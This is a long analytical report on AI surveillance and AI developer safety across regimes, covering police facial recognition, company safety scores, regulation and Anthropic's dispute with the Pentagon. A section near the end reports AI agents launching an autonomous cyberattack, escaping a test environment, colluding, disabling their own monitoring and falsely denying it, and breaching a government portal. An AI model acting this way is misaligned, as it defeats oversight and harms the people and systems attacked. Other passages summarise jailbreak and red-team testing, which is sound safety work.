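The victims have mainly gone to court, sometimes successfully. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, sued with the American Civil Liberties Union. In the 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000, agreed that police would no longer make arrests based only on a face match, and promised to review cases going back to 2017. The settlement applies only to Detroit. Some other cities have banned police facial recognition altogether, but The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

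Immigration enforcement has had fewer limits. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to photograph people in the street and search some 200 million images for a match. People can't refuse a scan, and the government may keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE had told his committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. A 2023 Homeland Security directive against relying on a face match alone disappeared from the department's website in 2025.

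Senators wrote letters demanding that ICE stop using the app, and Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026. They alleged that the app had been used more than 100,000 times. It was still in use in early 2026. That January in Maine, an agent told a woman who was filming him that he was taking her details for a database and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having such a database.

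Foreigners living in the United States have had some protection from the courts. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. In September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by trying to deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech, but the ruling did not forbid the AI searches.

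Public pressure has had more effect on number plate readers, cameras that log every passing car. Flock Safety runs the largest network. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock then ended a trial programme with federal agencies, and cities including Austin and Evanston dropped their contracts, but the network as a whole kept growing.

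In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) warns that AI policing may be pushing democracies towards authoritarianism, but thinks American courts and lawmakers could still prevent it. Americans whom the police wrongly jailed got money and sometimes new rules, while the people most exposed to Mobile Fortify had to rely on senators and state governments to object for them. So far, this mixed record is close to what the conditional view predicts.

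### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police use cameras on vans and facial recognition software to compare the faces of passersby with a watchlist, and officers stop people the software matches. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning about 3.1 million faces over 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. These led to 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,300 faces. The force recorded ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people.

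The force described this as an error rate of 0.0003% of all faces scanned. For someone the police have just stopped, the share of alerts that are wrong matters more. There must have been at least 962 alerts, so that share was about 1% or less. In the Met's early trials it was 81%, according to an independent review that Feldstein (2019) cites. If the cameras had wrongly flagged even 1% of faces, police would have stopped about 31,000 innocent people in a year.

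Police facial recognition has become more accurate, but its legal basis is still disputed. The UK Parliament has never passed a statute specifically on it. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had scanned, challenged the force with the help of the campaign group Liberty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on watchlists and where to put the cameras. The force paused its use of the technology, rewrote its policy and then resumed.

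Opponents have continued to use the courts. Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers stopped in London after a false match in 2024, brought a case with the director of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, an official watchdog, supported the challenge and called the Met's policy unlawful. The High Court heard the case in January 2026. In the same month, while it was consulting the public on a new legal framework, the government announced that it would increase the number of vans from 10 to 50.

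Police also search still images against a national database, where they accepted more errors to get more leads. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had tightened the matching threshold after learning that the software wrongly matched women, Black people and Asian people more often. Forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the decision within a month. British police faced the same choice between types of error that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe in China. The consequences were much smaller, but the police made the decision in private, and the public learned of it only from documents that journalists obtained.

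### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union has gone furthest in writing limits into law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

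The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and using only someone's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. It doesn't apply to national security. Police may still search recorded footage under looser rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start of those rules.

The European Parliament voted for a full ban in 2023, after campaigns by digital rights groups, but the member states' elected governments insisted on these exceptions during the final negotiations. Feldstein (2022) had predicted that the Union would probably require court approval instead of banning whole categories of technology, and that is more or less what happened for the police. The law is still much stricter than anything that binds police in Britain or at the federal level in the United States.

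In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who went anyway. V-Dem classifies Hungary as an electoral autocracy, although it is an EU member. Rights groups argued that the law broke the EU's AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June, and the police then said they would not take action against those who had taken part. The size of the crowd protected the marchers, since no European authority had stopped the law by then. Hungarian voters removed the government in April 2026.

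### Six systems compared

If regime type mattered most, surveillance systems in democracies and autocracies should have different weaknesses. Sania, Ziosi and Barez expected this pattern when they compared six systems, from first idea to current state, in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). The table uses their classification of the countries, which predates V-Dem's decision to stop calling the United States a liberal democracy.

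| System | Country | What it does | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States (liberal democracy) | Log passing cars for police, businesses and residents' associations | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain (electoral democracy) | Match faces in crowds with a watchlist | Expanding |
| Slimme Check | Netherlands (liberal democracy) | Flagged welfare applications in Amsterdam for fraud checks | Scrapped |
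| Lavender | Israel (electoral democracy) | Rated people in Gaza as possible militants | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China (closed autocracy) | Flags people in Xinjiang for investigation | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia (electoral autocracy) | Takes payment by face in the Moscow metro, and helps police find protesters | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses under every kind of regime. Governments combined data that people had provided for other purposes. Exemptions or missing laws left the police free to decide how to use the results. Operators trusted the systems too much or checked them only as a formality. For example, officers have to give a reason when they search Flock's data, but many enter one too vague for an audit to catch misuse. Some systems also treated minorities worse, on purpose in Xinjiang and by accident in Amsterdam.

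Flock's network shows that surveillance doesn't need a powerful central authority. Thousands of police forces, businesses and residents' associations own the cameras or the data, so no single body can be held responsible, and federal agents can ask a friendly local officer to run a search that state law would forbid them to run themselves. Moscow's Sfera system was more centralised. The city introduced it as a convenient way to pay, and in 2022 police used it to detain 141 people over protests, including some who were detained before public holidays, before any protest had taken place.

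The study is good evidence that democracies can build systems with the same faults, but weaker evidence that regime type makes little difference. Sania and colleagues looked for features that help repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They recorded which features each system had but not how much harm it did, so a plate reader with poor audits and a platform used to send people to camps can be listed as sharing a feature. They chose cases with plenty of public information in English and warn that six such different systems can't support general conclusions.

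Their own results suggest that regime type matters for what happens after a system fails. Outside evaluators tested only the British vans and the Dutch software. Only Amsterdam formally shut a system down. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project, and the city ended it when a trial showed that it did no better than the city's caseworkers and was still biased. But one cancelled welfare project among four systems from democracies is a low rate of correction.

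### What Chinese citizens and courts have changed

Chinese people also object to facial recognition, and they have won some limits on companies. In 2019 the law professor Guo Bing sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had required visitors to scan their faces. The courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him about 1,000 yuan. In 2021 China's highest court told judges to protect people from businesses that force them to accept face scans, and residents of housing compounds gained the right to enter without one. National rules in force since June 2025 add further limits.

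None of this restrains the police. When the government published a draft of the rules in 2023, *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* noted that security forces would still be able to identify people without permission. Guo and Bridges both sued over scans of their faces and won, but Guo sued a safari park and Bridges sued a police force. No Chinese court is known to have ruled against the police in a case like Bridges's.

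Public anger has sometimes changed how officials use surveillance. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which barred them from travelling, because many were coming to protest about frozen savings. After an outcry online, the city punished five officials. That November, people in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns, and on 7 December Beijing dropped most of its Covid controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a regime shifting abruptly from too much control to too little once the backlash became damaging, though the economy and the spread of the virus also put pressure on it to relax controls.

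The protesters changed the policy but gained no protection from the tools used to enforce it. In the weeks after the demonstrations, police used phone location data and cameras to trace people who had attended, and detained some of them.

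## Whether AI developers in democracies build and release more safely

A police force decides how to use an AI system, but the developer decides how thoroughly to test it and which safeguards to build in. Amodei's plan for slowing AI down assumes that American developers test and safeguard their systems more carefully than Chinese ones. The leading American companies publish far more about their testing. But the American lead is much smaller when comparisons are based on harms instead of documents, or leave out the top three companies.

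### A scorecard of nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Tegmark co-founded the institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

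| Company | Parent company's home | Overall score | Published a safety framework | Published dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
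| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes | Some |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between those averages, and Mistral, which is based in a democracy with strict AI laws, scored lowest.

A safety framework is a company's own statement of which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has those abilities. Testers might ask it to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer, often using a version that doesn't refuse such requests. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and concluded that it needed strong safeguards. Meta decided that its Muse Spark model would be "high risk"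 for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and released it with safeguards in place. Z.ai published its GLM-5 model's score on a hacking benchmark, but not as part of any risk assessment.

Outside testing can change a model before release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's newest model on 26 October, three weeks before launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help getting around DNA-order screening, which is meant to stop people buying dangerous genes. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

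The leading companies' safety testing still has large gaps. The graders found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI said some outside testing had finished only after its staff had used the model widely for a while. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models, but never did.

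The strongest evidence against developers in democracies is their retreat from promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause if their models became too dangerous, and all four have since weakened or dropped those promises. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which doesn't commit them to restraint if rivals press ahead. The structural view of rivalry predicts this outcome, although the companies have kept publishing their tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

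### What publication does to the scores

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method makes it hard to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. For example, companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models from theft, so the graders couldn't assess it. Only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered the institute's survey. To reduce bias, staff gave the graders a summary of Chinese rules, because Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, even draft ones, while American companies tend to publish their own pledges.

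Converting each domain's letter grades back into points shows how much the gap depends on the subject:

| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | 0.7 | 0.0 |
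| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A company that publishes nothing can hardly score well in the first four domains. The gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which covers benchmark results, safeguards, serious incidents and military work. Graders marked xAI down because users had generated sexual images of children with its chatbot, and criticised OpenAI and Google over lawsuits in which plaintiffs blame chatbots for users' deaths.

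But the current harms domain probably understates the American lead, because American plaintiffs and reporters bring such cases to light, and a Chinese family with the same complaint would find that harder. The five domains that rely on published documents probably exaggerate the lead.

Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the releases had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested in private. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so most can't have been flagship models, and many came out before publishing safety tests was normal anywhere.

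### Resistance to misuse

Outsiders can test a finished model whatever its developer discloses. Testers usually try "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four American models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, and Grok's weakest area cost $24. All the weaknesses were to known types of attack that other developers already defend against. The companies share a regime, a legal system and much of their workforce, so these can't explain the difference.

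Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows a similar spread in a public competition in November 2026. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 6% chance of breaking the first model and a 91% chance of breaking the second. Both models come from American companies.

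Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning that Nvidia publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run and alter it. Open-weight models also did worst in a new tracker of how AI agents behave, according to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026). SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which measures how often models refuse hazardous biology requests, found the strongest safeguards in a handful of very capable models whose developers keep the weights private. It adds that those safeguards provide little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

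Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which lowers their scores on these tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai can protect only the service it runs itself, while a company that keeps its weights private can also repair a model after a jailbreak.

Publishing weights makes Chinese models easier to study. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well open-weight models can hack, and planned to include Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as soon as its weights were released. By contrast, developers can change the models they host without announcing it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model would answer rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

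### What the law requires

By December 2026 all three jurisdictions had binding rules, but the rules cover different things. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main American state laws.

| Rule | Status | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public |
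| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments by the release of each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
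| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and risk-assessment summaries, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors |

China's rules are the strictest about timing, since a company can't launch a public chatbot until the authorities have registered it. Companies that break the rules can face heavy fines, suspension or removal from app stores. The standard used to assess chatbots covers 31 kinds of risk. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including terrorism, violence, pornography and incitement to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination and privacy violations. Under the 2024 version, a company prepares at least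 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

This is a real test, and it covers some harms that American law leaves to private lawsuits. But no binding Chinese rule explicitly addresses severe risks from the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help make a biological weapon. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the risks but requires tests only of hacking ability. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular testing for loss of control but isn't binding. The binding rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

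European and American rules have roughly the opposite emphasis. They focus on catastrophic harm, don't address political loyalty, and let companies release models without prior approval. The US state laws mostly require developers to publish a plan, follow it, and summarise the resulting risk assessments when they release a new model, but they let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The index's evidence ends two months before European regulators could fine anyone, so Mistral's last place doesn't show that the EU AI Act has failed.

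*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to meet the terms of the White House accord. The accord is not legally binding. SpaceX now owns xAI, where the index's graders had found no sign of a meaningful safety team. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

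### The June withdrawal

The US government has already blocked models without such a law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for foreign sales, to force the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The government cited the national security risk of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI then limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and opened it to everyone on 9 July.

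Defenders of the democratic case can say that an American agency stopped a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars within days, over a risk that China's assessment doesn't formally cover. But officials made this decision with little involvement from courts or Congress. An executive order that month had said the government was not creating a licensing system, but one now exists in practice, according to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The White House has a framework for testing advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

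So by late 2026 both governments could hold back a model. China was more open about its criteria, since Chinese companies can read the standard their models have to meet. American companies can speak more freely about how the government treats them. Anthropic published a statement on the order while it was in force, and journalists and members of Congress could take up the matter. China's regulator publishes lists of registered services but not of those it rejected, so outsiders rarely learn of a refusal.

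### The agents that misbehaved

The worst known safety failures of 2026 happened at American companies. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Anthropic's models had also escaped a supposedly secure testing environment and hacked into companies. Later disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents had been covertly cooperating beforehand, and members of Congress demanded action.

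*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026).

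In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's 15-day reporting deadline may not have helped, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and companies report to California rather than to the Australian government.

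Counts of published incidents are worthless for comparing developers' safety because some developers disclose more than others. By that measure, OpenAI would be the most dangerous developer in the world and Chinese companies would be among the safest. These cases count against a democracy's developers only because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI's openness was also limited, as a foreign government waited about three months for news of an intrusion into its own system.

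If a Chinese company's agents made a comparable attack on Hugging Face, the platform would still see it. But the world learned who was responsible for the earlier attack because OpenAI said so. Without a similar admission, investigators might well blame human hackers working for the Chinese state.

Chinese developers sometimes disclose failures themselves. The Future of Life Institute's graders thought Alibaba had properly handled a case in which one of its agents acted without permission. When a company prefers to hide a failure, the other routes to public disclosure are weak. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but the authorities don't have to tell the public. Bequelin describes strict controls on the media, universities and online speech, which would make it hard for an employee or a reporter to publish the story.

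American employees have more room to speak. An Anthropic resignation attracted wide attention in September, and Huo reports in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that some researchers think safety work is falling behind the race. According to a note published with Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly pressing their employers over unreleased models that might be too powerful to launch safely.

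A Chinese failure would therefore have some chance of becoming public if it harmed someone abroad, but much less if it stayed inside the company or the country. That doesn't make many hidden failures likely, since Chinese companies have less computing power and so probably run fewer and less capable agents.

### Why the companies differ

Regime type is only one possible reason for the gap between American and Chinese developers, and four others explain much of it.

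Distance from the frontier is one possible explanation for the gap in safety scores. Tests for dangerous abilities matter most to companies whose models might have them, and the three companies with the highest safety scores also make the most capable models. Without these three, the companies from democracies (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies' 0.74. This comparison includes only three companies on each side and can't show how a Chinese company would behave if it led the field. If democracy helped the American leaders get ahead, for instance by attracting researchers and investors, leaving them out also hides part of democracy's effect. Still, the comparison suggests that companies behind the frontier tend to have weak safety practices under both kinds of regime.

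Trailing the most capable models will become a weaker excuse for poor safeguards as the trailing developers improve. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, told The Next Web that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model without working safeguards can be more dangerous than the best model with them.

Open-weight release is probably the best explanation for the results on misuse, because Nvidia's model did badly too. Politics could influence the decision to publish weights, but there is also an obvious commercial reason. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users can still win them by letting them run the model themselves. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models exposes the limits of relying on developers to control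 safeguards. That is a serious problem, but it would be the same if the models came from a democracy such as France.

Competition led American companies to weaken their promises to pause, while customers and lawsuits push them to avoid scandals. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. It also reports that a political fund launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while groups that favour regulation had become a major force in the midterm elections. Lawsuits by elected officials and contested elections are part of what makes a country a democracy, so this pressure is partly an effect of regime type. It hasn't been strong enough to fix xAI's safety practices, even though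 xAI faces the same courts as Anthropic.

State priorities matter most for the Chinese companies, which work hardest on what their government tests, and that has mainly been forbidden content. The index's graders called it "complete passivity" for a company to leave its strategy on extreme risks entirely to the government. This pattern is autocratic in that the state decides and companies have little reason to go beyond its demands, but it also means that Chinese practice could improve quickly without a change of regime. Thorbecke thinks safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a side issue, and Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House in September. If Beijing added tests for weapons and loss of control to its registration process, Chinese companies would have to pass them before every public launch. That would go further than the American state laws, which make large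 developers publish the results of their own risk assessments but don't require a model to pass any test.

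## Whether democratic checks hold when a government wants fewer limits

The case for trusting democracies with powerful AI depends on checks that still work when a government wants to avoid them. The best-documented test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In 2026 the company refused to let its own government use its AI without limits, and the government tried to shut it out of federal and military business. Anthropic sued, so many of the emails, memos and deadlines are now in court records.

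### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seems to have accepted these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

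According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The order also states that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

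Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from all business with the company, even work unrelated to the armed forces. The war with Iran began on 28 February. The four-page memo justifying the label is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March.

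### Who should decide what is allowed

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should make these decisions. Americans elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that forbids what the law allows is taking a decision away from voters, like a truck maker that tells the army where it may drive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Even someone who dislikes this administration could worry about the principle, because a company that can veto domestic surveillance under one president could veto the defense of an ally under the next.

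The Pentagon also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also wrote that when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, it made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

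Anthropic relies on Amodei's two objections, that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law is out of date. It accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei told officials he did not object to the operation abroad, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The undisputed evidence also weakens Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown, because once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what officers ask it.

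The disagreement is largely about how much protection the word "lawful" provides. American agencies can legally buy bulk data about Americans, and the Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons. In practice, "any lawful use" means any use that the government's lawyers approve, until a court or Congress stops it.

If officials are to set the limits, they need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's responsible-AI council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon was therefore asking for Anthropic's limits to be removed when it had few people to apply its own, though this doesn't make a company the right body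 to decide.

### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems by late February, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the wording it published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and barred using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring the intentional surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked rushed. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater". Press reports in April said Google had also accepted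 any lawful use in a classified contract.

Refusals would have to be very common to leave the Pentagon without a supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies make good enough AI and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. All four would then refuse only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Even with a 70% chance each, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to do the same.

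Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and several trade associations also filed briefs for Anthropic.

### Two courts, opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. The courts disagreed:

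| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
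| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the Constitution | Did no harm that a court needed to correct, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Struck down the label and blocked Trump's ban and the boycott by contractors | Left the label in place |

Lin based her ruling largely on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin's ruling allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic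 for its criticism.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 2-1 appeals court ruling, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic shapes what the military can do with Claude because it trains each new version. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

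The laws differ, which explains much of the disagreement, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the contract term and publicly criticised the Pentagon on the same day. Two other facts favour Lin's explanation, because wanting a dependable supplier would not account for them. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the label, and Hegseth's boycott covered business unrelated to military systems.

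Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. She thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate subversion and deception, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been open about its limits and enforced them through a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

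Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, made a similar point in October. They said the ruling would apply nationwide because Congress gave only this court the power to review such labels (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less chance to defend itself than an alleged foreign terrorist group. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

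### Which checks worked

Anthropic's refusal did little to constrain the Pentagon. The company kept its two limits, but the government got the terms it wanted from other suppliers. Military officers could also keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

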